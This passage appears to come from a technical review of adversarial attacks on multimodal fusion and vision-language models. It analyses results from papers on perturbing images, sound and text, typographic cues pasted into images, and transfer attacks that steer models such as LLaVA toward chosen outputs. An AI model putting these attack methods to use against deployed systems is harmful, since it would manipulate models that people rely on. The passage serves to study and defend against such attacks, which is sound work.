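| Broken interaction | The encoders' outputs still show both bits correctly, but the model gets their exclusive-or wrong | Synergy errors occur only where a bit is missing or reversed |

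To support the first answer, an experiment has to show that a fall in U1 + S at the input explains the model's errors. The fall alone is not enough, because any net loss from a single-modality attack is complementary by definition. If the refitted decoders still find the right answer where the model fails, the information was available, so its loss cannot explain the failure.

To test for faulty weighing, a researcher can scale down modality 1's contribution in steps and leave the rest of the model alone. Refitting the whole decoder is a weaker test because the decoder might learn to reverse the false evidence, which would fix the errors without changing how it weighs the modalities. In the copying task, the decoder recovers completely once modality 1 has less weight than modality 2, provided the threshold is reset to half the sum of the weights.

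Testing for broken interaction requires fitting the probes that read the two bits on clean data. A probe refitted on attacked data could learn to undo a reversal, making a flipped bit look intact. If the clean-fitted probe misreads modality 1's bit, the fusion step may be working correctly on a false input. The fault lies in combining the bits only when both are right and the answer is wrong.

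## Interpreting attacks on fusion models

Papers on attacks against fusion models usually report accuracy before and after the perturbation, but do not estimate R, U1, U2 or S. Two comparisons can still narrow down the cause of a failure. The accuracy of a separate model trained only on the unattacked modalities indicates roughly what a predictor could achieve by ignoring the attacked modality. Removing the attacked modality from the fusion model's input can show whether that modality has become useless or is misleading the model.

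### Early results with two inputs

*Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested MFNet, a network that labels every pixel of a street scene from a colour image and a thermal one. The dataset has 1,569 image pairs, about half of them taken in daytime, and nine classes including the background. The table gives the overlap between predicted and true regions under PGD attack, as a percentage of its value on clean images. ε is on a scale from 0 to 255.

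| Attacked input | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 52.8 | 36.9 | 28.6 |
| Thermal | 55.2 | 40.6 | 33.2 |
| Both | 35.0 | 27.6 | 27.3 |

At the largest ε, attacking the colour image alone did almost as much harm as attacking both images. MFNet's mean class accuracy was 11.7% under the colour-only attack and 11.1% under the joint attack, so the clean thermal image hardly helped. A model that labelled every pixel as background would also score 11.1%, because it would be right on only one of the nine classes.

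Yu and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully use complementary information to resist attacks. In terms of R, U and S, this conclusion concerns shared information, since a thermal image can only replace what it has in common with the colour image. The results also do not show that the thermal image contained enough information to label the scene, because they include no model with thermal input alone. The attack may have succeeded because the model weighed the shared evidence poorly, or because the colour image was indispensable. The PGD search also seems weak, since a good many-step search should do at least as much harm as a single step. At ε = 10, PGD on the colour image left 52.8% of the clean value, while the one-step attack left 41.9%.

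Hateful memes seem a better place to look for damage to synergy, because their meaning often depends on how picture and caption interact. Some memes in the Hateful Memes dataset have a counterpart with the same caption, a different picture and the opposite label, so the caption alone does not determine their label. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Multimodal Models under Realistic Gray Box Assumptions*, Evtimov, Howes and colleagues (2020) attacked six fusion models on this dataset and reported the percentage of originally correct answers that each attack overturned.

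| Attacker | Image attack | Text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the model | 98 | 25–30 |
| Access to the training data only | 44 | 16–19 |
| No access, random changes | 5–8 | 9–15 |

The 98% applies to the three models that compute image features with a network trained end to end. The other three use an object detector with a step that blocks gradients. A cruder attack overturned 24% of their correct answers, which Evtimov and colleagues call a lower bound.

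Combined attacks on image and text caused errors in up to 73% of cases, compared with averages of 45% for image attacks and 30% for text attacks. These numbers do not measure how much an attacker gains by combining modalities. The 73% is for the worst-affected model, with an attacker who had only the training data. The 45% and 30% are averages over several models and involve attackers with different kinds of access.

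With two classes, a model guessing at random would still classify about half of the memes correctly. Lost information alone therefore cannot explain a 98% failure rate, and the perturbed images must have been evidence for the wrong class. The 45% and 30% averages could result from either lost information or misleading evidence.

The experiment is weaker evidence about synergy because the models had barely learned the task, with clean accuracy between 58.8% and 63.2%. A model that could reliably classify a fifth of the memes and guessed the rest would score about 60%, and two thirds of its correct answers would be luck. The greater success of image attacks also doesn't mean that the models relied more on images. Evtimov and colleagues describe the models as heavily dependent on text, and an image attack could adjust every pixel slightly, while a text attack had to work with typos, emojis and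 unusual characters.

One of their attacks explicitly targets the interaction between the modalities. It perturbs the picture of a hateful meme until its features resemble those of the picture in a harmless meme with the same caption, or the reverse. Across the 483 memes with such a counterpart, it succeeded about 45% of the time. But a fusion step that receives the features of a harmless picture and outputs "harmless" is combining its inputs correctly. The error is in the image features, so this success is not evidence that the attack disrupts the interaction between the modalities.

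### A clean picture that doesn't help

Tian and Xu make the comparison that the thermal study lacks. Besides Kinetics-Sounds, they used MIT-MUSIC, which has 520 usable videos of solo performances on 11 instruments. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and the attack is PGD.

| Condition | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion model, both clean | 88.46 | 72.42 |
| Fusion model, sound attacked | 13.46 | 6.22 |
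| Picture-only model, clean | 81.73 | 66.08 |
| Fusion model, picture attacked | 1.92 | 1.90 |
| Sound-only model, clean | 59.62 | 35.99 |
| Fusion model, both attacked | 0.00 | 0.77 |

On Kinetics-Sounds, the attack on the sound lowered the fusion model's performance by 66 points. Switching to the picture-only model would have lowered performance by six points, so losing the information that sound adds to the picture cannot account for most of the damage.

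The model's design also rules out the possibility that the attack broke an interaction between the modalities. The model joins the two feature vectors and applies a single linear layer, so each class's score is the sum of a term from the sound, a term from the picture and a constant, with no later step in which the modalities interact. Attacking the sound left the picture's term unchanged, but made the sound's term larger than the picture's.

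This fits faulty weighing well, but the 66.08% comes from a separately trained model, and the fusion model's picture branch may have been worse. In that case, the information was in the picture, but the fusion model had never learned to extract it. Scaling down the sound's term in the existing model would distinguish these two possibilities.

Their second model does have an interaction that an attack can disturb. It chooses which regions of the picture to emphasise by comparing the sound's feature vector with the features at each position. Perturbing only the sound moved the emphasis away from the cello or the cards that were making the noise, so the attack disrupted how the model processed an intact picture. The evidence is a set of example images, with no count of how often this happened.

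Tian and Xu also compared five ways of combining the features on MIT-MUSIC. Under a one-step joint attack, accuracy fell to 15.38% with concatenation and 3.85% with plain addition. They suggest that more interaction inside the fusion step weakens robustness. But adding the vectors before a linear layer involves no more interaction than concatenating them, and only forces both modalities to share weights. The test set also had just 104 videos, so these accuracies correspond to 16 and 4 correct answers.

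Their defence has two parts. During training, a penalty on the cosine similarity between the sound and picture features pushes the two apart. At test time, the model replaces each feature vector with a sparse combination of stored vectors from clean training clips, which is meant to filter out the perturbation. With one-step attacks on MIT-MUSIC, the results in per cent were:

| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
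|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| Features pulled together | 89.42 | 52.88 | 45.19 | 31.73 |
| Features pushed apart | 91.35 | 70.19 | 46.15 | 36.54 |
| Pushed apart, with stored features | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |

This does not prove that redundancy is harmful, although Tian and Xu argue that a second modality is useful for the distinctions it adds, not for repeating the first. Cosine similarity does not measure R. Two encoders can both hold the complete label along perpendicular directions, with zero similarity and full redundancy. Even the best defence, at 73.08% with the sound attacked, also did worse than a model that never had sound.

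That last comparison matters for judging any defence, because a picture-only model is perfectly robust to attacks on sound. Another defence that Tian and Xu tested, from earlier work on images, scored 83.65% on clean inputs and 81.73% with the sound attacked, apparently because it had nearly stopped using the sound. Tian and Xu therefore score each defence by adding the change in clean accuracy to the change in average accuracy under attack, which penalises a defence for giving up useful input. The defence that nearly ignored sound still received a positive score.

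### Two copies, three copies

The model failed to detect that the sound was wrong, even if the picture had the answer. Part of this difficulty exists for any decoder, as an analogy with the repetition code, which sends every bit several times, shows. With two copies and one error, the receiver gets a 0 and a 1, so it can detect the error but can't identify the correct copy. With three copies, the majority is right as long as only one is wrong. In general, n copies allow the receiver to detect up to n − 1 errors but to correct only those that affect fewer than half of the copies.

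The coin-toss attack on the copying task works only while the choice of modality is secret, because a receiver who knows which copies are unreliable needs only one good copy.

The analogy covers only shared information. In the exclusive-or task, all four combinations of the two bits can occur on clean data, so a flipped bit never produces a conflict. Information unique to one modality also has no second copy to compare it with. Unlike bits, real signals can provide other evidence, since a perturbation may leave recognisable traces in the attacked input, or one sensor may be known to be more reliable. A defence with two modalities may therefore still work, but it needs evidence beyond the disagreement between them.

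In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested models with three inputs and attacked only one, using word replacement for text and PGD for other inputs. The models recognised actions in kitchen videos (EPIC-Kitchens), detected objects in traffic scenes (KITTI) and judged the sentiment of film reviews (CMU-MOSI). For comparison, the researchers also trained models on just the two clean inputs. The table gives accuracy for verbs and for positive or negative sentiment, and average precision for cars.

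| Task and attacked input | Two clean inputs only | Standard fusion, attacked | Odd-one-out fusion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen verbs, video frames | 55.8 | 0.1 | 48.0 |
| Kitchen verbs, motion | 50.0 | 0.2 | 48.5 |
| Kitchen verbs, sound | 53.9 | 0.1 | 46.5 |
| Cars, colour image | 90.4 | 14.3 | 85.1 |
| Cars, laser depth map | 93.2 | 1.6 | 87.8 |
| Cars, stereo depth map | 92.8 | 3.6 | 89.8 |
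| Sentiment, sound | 78.6 | 56.9 | 73.2 |
| Sentiment, video | 73.4 | 51.2 | 69.9 |
| Sentiment, text | 69.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 |

On clean inputs, standard fusion scored 59.0 for verbs, 93.5 for cars and 79.8 for sentiment. Removing an input and retraining lowered the score by between almost nothing and ten points, while attacking that input usually eliminated most of the performance. Under attack, the model gave the wrong answer even when two sources, a majority, supported the right one.

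The unattacked modalities lost because ordinary fusion does not give each modality one equal vote. Yang, Lin and colleagues also averaged the outputs of three single-modality models, which they describe as soft voting, and verb accuracy under attack was still below 1%. Averaging does not limit how much one modality can change the result. If two modalities each score the right verb 2 points above a wrong one, and the attacked modality scores the wrong verb 10 points above the right one, the wrong verb wins by an average of 2 points. A majority count or a median would have chosen the right verb.

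The attacker does not need to know about the other inputs. In the paper's *Supplementary Materials*, the same researchers computed perturbations on single-modality models and then gave the altered inputs to the fusion model. Verb accuracy fell to between 0.5% and 1.5%. Because these perturbations were computed without information about the clean inputs or how the model combines them, their success suggests that one modality provided very strong false evidence, not that the attack was tailored to the interaction.

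### Finding the odd one out

The defence of Yang, Lin and colleagues tries to turn an unknown error into a known one. It keeps the feature extractors of an ordinary model frozen and replaces the fusion step:

1. A small network receives the features of all k modalities. It returns k + 1 probabilities, one for each modality being the perturbed one and one for none being perturbed.
2. Alongside it are k + 1 fusion networks. Each of the first k leaves out a different modality, and the last uses all of them.
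3. The model adds up the outputs of the fusion networks, weighted by the probabilities from step 1.
4. In training, PGD attacks each modality in turn, with access to the whole defended model. The fusion part learns both to name the attacked modality and to complete the task.

If the first network assigns a high probability to the sound being false, nearly all the weight goes to the fusion network that doesn't use sound. Compared with earlier robust fusion methods, this approach raised performance under attack by 7.8 to 25.2 points on action recognition, 19.7 to 48.2 on object detection and 1.6 to 6.7 on sentiment. On KITTI, it required training only about 3.3% of the model's parameters on attacked data.

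The supplement reports a control that picks the odd modality at random. Its verb accuracy under attack was 0.0%, so the extra fusion networks do not help without detection.

The trained detector identified the attacked input 93.5% to 98.2% of the time on KITTI and 73.4% to 88.6% of the time in the kitchen videos, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers attribute the gap to greater redundancy in KITTI. Each KITTI input alone detected cars almost as well as all three together, with average precisions of 92.9, 87.0 and 88.3 against 93.5. In the kitchen videos, single inputs recognised between 39.6% and 53.2% of verbs, and all three together recognised 59.0%. This agrees with the repetition-code argument, but three tasks that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for a general rule. The detector may also have learned to recognise traces of PGD within one modality, which would require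 no shared information.

An experiment in the supplement is closer to a repetition code. On UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, the researchers treated several frames from one video as separate inputs and attacked one of them. A late fusion model, which processes the frames separately and averages the results, was right 46.9% of the time with two frames, 62.0% with three, 66.7% with four and 67.0% with five. Without an attack, accuracy stayed between 72% and 74%. The third frame brought the largest gain, as expected from the analogy with a repetition code. Averaging is a simpler explanation for some of the improvement, since the attacked frame's share of the result falls from a half to a third and then a quarter.

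A model that joined the frames before processing them scored only 16.3% to 22.5%. Yang, Lin and colleagues suggest that early fusion lets the attacked input affect how the network extracts features from the clean ones. On the sentiment task, an early-fusion transformer scored 15.9% when the sound was attacked, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while late fusion scored 56.9%. These results come closest of any in their study to supporting the idea that attacks break the interaction between inputs. However, the models differed in more than when they fused the inputs, and no one checked whether the features of the clean inputs were intact.

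Three modalities are also not always independent sources. KITTI's stereo depth map comes from camera images, so an attacker who alters what the cameras see could affect both the depth map and the colour image, putting the false sources in the majority. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports that misleading cues promoting the same wrong answer in both picture and sound did more harm than cues in either one alone. Such aligned attacks on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview succeeded on 9.27% of visual questions and 19.85% of audio questions.

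### Margins, weights and vulnerability

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024) explain in four steps how one modality can come to dominate. They analyze the same type of model as Tian and Xu, with separate encoders and one linear layer.

**Margins.** Let φ1 and φ2 be the features of the two modalities, y the right class and j its closest rival. The linear layer has a weight vector for every class in each modality. For modality 1, let d1 be the vector for y minus the vector for j. The single-modality margin is

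ζ1 = d1 · φ1 / ‖d1‖

It is positive if modality 1 alone favours the correct class, and it grows as that modality's features get further from the boundary between the two classes.

**Integration factors.** The model's total lead for the right class over the rival is

c1ζ1 + c2ζ2 + β, with c1 = ‖d1‖ and c2 = ‖d2‖

These factors are the weights in the bound given earlier, and β is its constant.

**The bound.** Let τ1 and τ2 be the fastest rates at which each margin can change as its input changes. If the attacker may perturb both inputs, every successful perturbation must have a size of at least

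(c1ζ1 + c2ζ2 + β) / √((c1τ1)² + (c2τ2)²)

where size is the square root of the sum of squared changes. The earlier bound, for an attack on modality 1 alone, has c1τ1 as its denominator.

The vulnerability indicator η1 = c1τ1 combines how easily modality 1's margin moves with how much the model relies on that modality. All three bounds have the same numerator, so the modality with the larger η has the lower guarantee.

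As an invented example, suppose that sound contributes 2.0 to the lead and video 0.4, with β = 0, η = 4 for sound and η = 0.5 for video. To succeed, an attack on sound alone must have a size of at least 0.6, and an attack on video alone at least 4.8. For a joint attack the limit is 0.595, almost the same as for sound alone, so the robustness of the video hardly protects the model.

Ordinary training tends to produce this imbalance. Once the easier modality can classify most examples reliably, the model learns little from the other, whose margin stays small. The easier modality also receives a larger integration factor. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) extends the bound to late fusion and likewise concludes that larger single-modality margins increase robustness.

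Yang, Wei and colleagues use the bound to derive a training method called Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT). It first changes the linear layer so that the class vectors within each modality have length one and are perpendicular to one another, while separate weights set the importance of each modality. The margins and the modality weights can then change independently. The first training step penalizes small margins, which mainly improves the neglected modality. The second adjusts only the modality weights to raise the bound.

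In the invented example, suppose the first step raises video's contribution from 0.4 to 1.6. The limit for attacks on sound then rises from 0.6 to 0.9. If the second step halves the weight of sound, sound's contribution falls to 1.0 and its η to 2, and the limit rises to 1.3. The clips stay the same throughout, and so do R, U1, U2 and S.

On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT raised accuracy under joint PGD attacks from 26.8% to 46.8%, and clean accuracy from 64.3% to 75.8%. In a model whose encoders exchange information midway, accuracy under PGD rose only from 32.1% to 33.6%. Perturbing the sound in such a model can also change the video's margin, so the bound needs an extra term. η1 becomes c1τ11 + c2τ21, where τ21 is the rate at which modality 1's input changes modality 2's margin. The extra term could measure how much an attack on one modality affects the model's reading of the clean one, but the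 paper reports no values for it.

### Attack compared with removal

The same experiments include a removal test. The table gives percentage accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds for the baseline (ordinary joint training) and four other methods. The attack is PGD of size 1.0 on one modality.

| Training method | Clean | Sound removed | Sound attacked | Video removed | Video attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
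| Baseline | 64.3 | 23.0 | 11.0 | 48.0 | 61.6 |
| Tian and Xu's defence | 62.7 | 23.9 | 31.4 | 46.6 | 57.6 |
| Adversarial training | 65.6 | 26.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 | 63.2 |
| CRMT | 75.8 | 59.1 | 32.7 | 56.0 | 68.2 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 76.2 | 62.6 | 46.4 | 54.7 | 69.8 |

In the baseline, performance was 12 points lower with the sound attacked than with it removed, so the attacked sound acted as false evidence. Removing the video lowered performance by 16.3 points, but attacking it lowered performance by only 2.7, so most of the video's contribution survived the attack.

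*Listening without Looking* (2025) tests a captioning model by replacing missing inputs with blank images and silence. Such replacements may mislead a model, which would make removal look more harmful than it is. This could exaggerate the gap between removal and attack for video, but it cannot explain why attacking the sound did more harm than removing it.

With the sound removed, the baseline was right on 23.0% of clips and CRMT on 59.1%, using the same data, so the video contained much more usable information than the baseline had learned to use. But CRMT still did 26 points worse with attacked sound than with none, a wider gap than the baseline's. It had learned to use the video better, but not to detect when the sound was misleading. Adversarial training and Tian and Xu's defence both did better with attacked sound than with none, though neither made much use of video alone.

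A removal test on images and text gives a similar result. On Food101, where the model identifies a dish from a photograph and text, clean accuracy was 82.2%. Removing the text lowered accuracy to 5.0%, while removing the photograph lowered it only to 78.3%. A PGD attack on the photograph lowered it to 72.8%. Attacking even a minor modality can therefore reduce accuracy more than removing it.

The two studies of Kinetics-Sounds also differ on which modality is more vulnerable. Attacks on the picture did more damage to Tian and Xu's model, and attacks on the sound to Yang, Wei and colleagues'. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) describes another audio-visual model that relies heavily on the picture. The two Kinetics-Sounds studies used different versions of the dataset, one with 27 classes and the other with 31, and different encoders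 and attack sizes. Still, this reversal would be surprising if the way information is divided between picture and sound in the clips determined which attack works.

### A medical study with the opposite conclusion

In *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) found multi-modal models more resilient than single-modality ones. The models classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal from the images and the accompanying text, using 3,999 cases collected by Indiana University. The researchers combined an image model and a text model in three ways. Early fusion joins the features and trains everything together. Late fusion trains the two classifiers separately, then trains a final layer on their predictions. The third method adds the predictions. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column shows the model that uses only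 the attacked modality.

| Attack | Early fusion | Late fusion | Simple sum | Attacked modality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.94 | 93.73 | 91.88 | – |
| Images, PGD, ε = 0.03 | 90.54 | 92.25 | 14.65 | 0.0 |
| Images, PGD, ε = 0.2 | 18.67 | 83.51 | 3.97 | 0.0 |
| Text, synonyms | 49.6 | 33.04 | 57.22 | 37.32 |
| Text, half the words deleted | 79.94 | 79.68 | 80.66 | 81.08 |

Much of the resilience comes from the text, which contains the radiologist's findings and impression from reading the X-ray. In a similar task, the model in *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion* (2026) reached 70.46% accuracy from images alone and 95.26% from text alone, and adding the images to the text gained 0.79 points. Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026), who used the Indiana data in *CheXFuse*, warn that adding a much weaker modality can even reduce performance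 below that of the stronger one. An image attack on such a task targets an input that adds almost no complementary information, so it can do little damage to a model that relies mostly on the text.

When the text was attacked, late fusion did slightly worse than the text model alone (33.04 against 37.32), even though the X-rays were clean. Mozhegova and colleagues replaced at most 40% of the words with synonyms, which did much more harm than deleting half of the words. This resembles an attack that is worse than removal, but the altered text would sometimes confuse people too. One altered report gives "cold-shoulder megacardia" as its impression, and another describes the lungs as "authorize". Unlike a faint change in pixels, such substitutions remove real evidence from the input.

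The clearest evidence of faulty weighting in a trained model comes from comparing late fusion with the simple sum. Both combine the outputs of separately trained image and text classifiers, and they differ mainly in the weights. Under the weaker PGD attack on images, late fusion scored 92.25 and the simple sum 14.65, although the text was clean and sufficient in both cases. Yet the simple sum did best when synonyms replaced words in the text, at 57.22. No fixed weighting was good against both attacks, which is another instance of the two-copy problem.

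The rest of the disagreement comes from what the papers compare fusion with. Mozhegova and colleagues call fusion more robust because it does better than a single-modality model *under the same attack*, a comparison that shows whether a second input helps at all. By that standard, Tian and Xu's fusion model also looked robust in places. With one-step attacks on MIT-MUSIC, it kept 15.38% accuracy when both inputs were attacked, while the attacked picture-only model kept 11.54% and the attacked sound-only model 0%. Tian and Xu were more pessimistic because they also compared their model with a *clean* single-modality one, which shows whether the model would be better off without the attacked input.

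### Larger models and other sensors

Newer systems remain vulnerable even when one input is clean. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou (2026) tested five fusion algorithms on object detection and depth estimation. Moderate camera perturbations severely degraded performance on both tasks, and Zhou found a clear asymmetry between the sensors. Cameras capture a great deal that radar does not, so the degradation could reflect a loss of complementary information, excessive reliance on the camera, or both.

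*FusionAudit* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) attacked only the images given to 18 vision-language models, which answer written questions about a picture. A question such as "What is the highest value in this chart?" gives very little information about the answer by itself. Almost all the information about the answer is therefore either unique to the image or synergistic, and the shared information, R, is close to zero. The clean text cannot replace what the attack damages in the image, so its failure to protect the model does not show that the model weighs its inputs badly.

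Zhang and colleagues combined pixel perturbations with misleading words visibly added to the image. At least one attack overturned 97.0% of the correct answers in models that attach an image encoder to an already trained language model, 88.4% in models with shallow fusion, and 75.6% in models that use visual information throughout the computation. The models with deeper fusion were therefore more robust here, contrary to the results from 2021. The researchers caution that this is only a correlation, because the deeper models also differ in family, scale and training data.

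They also found that models with deep fusion attended closely to a false answer pasted onto an image as text, and could read it out on request, but often did not adopt it. When an image editor worked the same answer into the scene as a natural-looking label, the label overturned another 20.6% of these models' correct answers. The pasted text seems to have had less effect partly because it looked out of place.

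### What accuracy can and cannot establish

High accuracy proves that a model's input contains information about the label. If the 27 classes in Kinetics-Sounds are equally common, Fano's inequality and the accuracies of Tian and Xu's single-modality models imply that the pictures carry at least 2.24 bits about the activity and the sound at least 0.80. But a decoder can fail on an input that contains the whole answer, so the near-zero scores under attack put no upper limit on the information that remained.

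The clean scores also do not establish how much information the modalities share. The label has 4.75 bits of entropy, so the modalities could provide 2.24 and 0.80 bits about it without any overlap, and the accuracies are consistent with R being zero. Overlap is unavoidable only when both modalities are very accurate by themselves, as in AV-MNIST. The collapse of a fusion model does not show that R fell either, since the copying-task decoder went from 100% to 0% accuracy while R was unchanged.

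Accuracy can reveal false evidence, and it can sometimes also rule out a loss of complementary information as the main cause of a failure. It does so when the clean inputs alone would have been enough for a correct prediction. This holds for the results on sound and video, kitchen actions, and traffic scenes, at least for separately trained models. The results on camera and radar, street scenes, and hateful memes do not show whether the clean inputs would have been enough.

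Telling unique information from synergy is even harder. Suppose the label in one task is a pair of independent bits, one in each modality, and the label in another task is the exclusive-or of the two bits. In both tasks, the best predictor is right half the time with one modality and always right with both. If an attacker replaces modality 1 with a random bit, accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both tasks, but by Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, the first task loses one bit of unique information and the second loses one bit of synergy.

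## Interpreting attacks on models that align images and text

CLIP only measures the similarity between an image's vector and a text's, with no fusion step that could weigh a clean input against an attacked one. Most attacks on such models work by changing that similarity. Whether this damages shared information depends on what information training has encoded in the vectors and on the task that uses them.

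### What contrastive training keeps

CLIP's way of training on correct and incorrect pairings is called *contrastive*. For image i in a batch of N pairs, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log( exp(s(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) )

Here xᵢ is the vector of image i, yⱼ is the vector of caption j, s is their similarity, and τ controls how heavily the closest wrong captions count. A second term does the same for each caption, with the images as candidates. The loss is low when every input lies closer to its partner than to the other candidates.

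Picking the right caption out of 1,024 takes ten bits of information, which can only come from content that the image and caption share. If no caption mentions the tide in a beach photograph, recording the tide in the image's vector does not lower the loss.

Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2025), in *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?*, argue that contrastive training learns only redundant information (R). Their formal result assumes that I(X1;Y|X2) and I(X2;Y|X1) are both close to zero, which means that neither modality has much complementary information and R is nearly all there is to learn. The result therefore doesn't show what contrastive training learns when complementary information is plentiful.

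The CoMM paper's experiment on pairs of Trifeature images is more informative. A contrastive model captured the shape that both images shared, but lost the texture unique to each image and the synergy between texture and colour. CoMM, the paper's own method, kept all three. It merges the two inputs into one vector before making any comparison, then trains the model to recognise altered versions of the same pair.

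Results on natural data were less uniform. Linear probes on the contrastive model's features detected humour with 50.1% accuracy and sarcasm with 53.5%, compared with 63.1% and 63.9% for CoMM. On a clinical dataset, the two models were nearly equal, at 66.7% and 66.4%. The models also differ in architecture, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference in accuracy.

CLIP itself probably keeps more than the Trifeature model did, because its training captions mention many different things. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) looked for content specific to one modality in CLIP's vectors. They sorted the dimensions by whether images or texts produced the larger values, then deleted one group at a time. Deleting the 426 image-dominant dimensions lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6% to 75.0%. Deleting 426 random dimensions lowered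 it to 75.7%, so the image-dominant ones mattered only slightly more. One of the image-dominant dimensions responded to repeating patterns in pictures and to the phrase "tufted upholstery" in captions, so they were not purely visual.

### Shared content and the task

Suppose that some coordinates of an image's vector hold content shared with captions, and the others hold content found only in images. If caption vectors are zero in the image-only coordinates, the inner product of an image and a caption depends only on the shared ones. An attacker who follows the gradient of this product will change only the shared coordinates. This follows from how the attack is constructed, so its success is not evidence that attacks in general mainly damage shared content.

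Cosine similarity divides the inner product by the lengths of the vectors, so an attack can lower it without damaging shared content. Suppose an image and its caption both have the vector (1, 0), where the second coordinate holds image-only information. Raising the image's second coordinate to 1 lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.71 but leaves the shared coordinate intact. The image's similarity to every other caption shrinks by the same factor, so the nearest caption stays the same. A change in the nearest caption is therefore better evidence of damage to shared content than a drop in similarity.

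Shared content is not tied to R either. Depending on the task, the same content can belong to any part of the decomposition. Suppose that a photograph shows a dog and its caption names the dog:

| Task | What the inputs provide about the label | Part |
|---|---|---|
| Name the animal in a captioned photograph | Image and caption each give the answer | R |
| Name the animal by comparing the image with a fixed list of class captions | Only the image varies between examples | U1 |
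| Decide whether an image and a caption belong together | Neither gives any hint without the other | S |

The second task is CLIP's usual method of classification, often called *zero-shot* because it needs no labelled training images. Every image is compared with the same list of captions, so the captions provide no information about which label is right. R cannot exceed the information the text provides, so R is zero and all the information about the label is unique to the image.

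In the third task, suppose that the mismatched pairs are made by shuffling the same images and captions. An image or a caption alone is then equally likely to come from a matched or a mismatched pair, so all the information is synergy, as in the exclusive-or task. Image-text retrieval, where the model searches a collection for the best match to a query, relies on the same kind of judgement.

These results follow from the three equations under any definition of redundancy that makes no part of the decomposition negative. An attack that separates a photograph from its caption can reduce R, U1 or S, even though it acts on the same shared content each time. Reporting "broken alignment" therefore does not identify which kind of task-relevant information the model lost.

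A fairer test of whether attacks do more damage to shared information needs a model that also retains the other kinds, and CoMM is a candidate. A researcher could perturb one Trifeature image to move the combined vector as far as possible, then use probes to check whether shape, texture or their relation to colour was damaged most. The test would still need the controls for fragile attributes described earlier.

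### What published attacks optimise

Most work on these attacks concerns *transfer*, where the attacker computes a perturbation on a source model and uses it against a different target model. Zhang, Huang and Bai (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual objective as enlarging the distance between perturbed and original features to break the alignment between modalities. This objective needs no label or particular task. The two kinds of objective are closely related, since moving an image away from its own clean vector tends to move it away from its caption too.

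Lu (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, compared three ways of guiding the search. The first perturbs the image and the text independently. The second, Co-Attack, uses one image with one caption. Lu's attack uses several matching captions and several rescaled copies of the image. On image-text retrieval, it raised the success rate of attacks transferred from ALBEF to TCL, two image-text models with a fusion step, by 9.78% to 30.21%.

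Two explanations fit this gain. One caption of a photograph may mention a dog and another the beach, so an attack guided by both covers more of the content that the photograph shares with text. Using several captions also makes the attack less dependent on how the source model represents any one of them, which would help transfer even if the perturbation affected no additional shared content.

Gao, Jia and colleagues (2024) focused on the second problem in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region*. They argued that Lu's attack still fits the source model too closely because it varies its examples only around the current perturbed input. Their method, DRA, also draws on the region between the clean input and successive perturbed versions. This widens the search but does not change which content is attacked, so its success provides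 little evidence about whether attacks damage shared or complementary information.

More recent attacks mostly refine the same objective. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) argues that the two earlier methods do not disrupt the alignment fully enough, because they use fixed interactions between modalities and do not use mismatched pairs as guidance.

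The Individual and Common feature Attack (I&CA) seems more relevant because its two parts resemble the question's distinction between complementary and shared information. Qian, Kong and Bao published it in *IEEE Transactions on Image Processing* in 2026. I&CA first drives apart the features within each modality, then suppresses the features common to both when the modalities interact. It also varies the images and texts during the search to avoid overfitting to one modality. On average, it transferred 6.15% better than DRA.

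Only this combined gain is known, so we can't tell whether disrupting individual or common features contributed more. "Individual features" also don't have to be unique information. If a contrastively trained image encoder holds mainly shared content, disrupting its features will damage mainly shared content. The two objectives had also been combined before. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), which reviews this family of attacks, describes the earlier VLP-Attack as combining an image-text loss with losses within each modality.

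Researchers use an *ablation* to separate the effects of an attack's parts, adding or removing one part at a time. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports an ablation of an attack that steers a model towards a chosen text. With the text target alone, the attack succeeded against LLaVA in 27.60% of cases. Adding a second term to the objective raised this to 66.10%, adding a third term instead raised it to 92.90%, and adding both raised it to 96.20%.

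The separate gains were 38.5 and 65.3 points, but the combined gain was only 68.6, partly because success cannot exceed 100%. How important each part appears therefore depends on which other parts are already present. A useful ablation of I&CA would test the individual part alone, the common part alone and both together, varying the inputs in the same way each time. This would show which objective helps an attack transfer, but to find out what information the models lost, researchers would also have to probe their features for shared and unique attributes.

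### Common to modalities or common to models

The literature on transfer uses "shared" and "common" in another sense that is easy to confuse with the first. In *Exploiting Shared Adversarial Features for Dynamic Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), shared features are those that several models extract and that are especially vulnerable to attack. They don't have to appear in both the image and the text.

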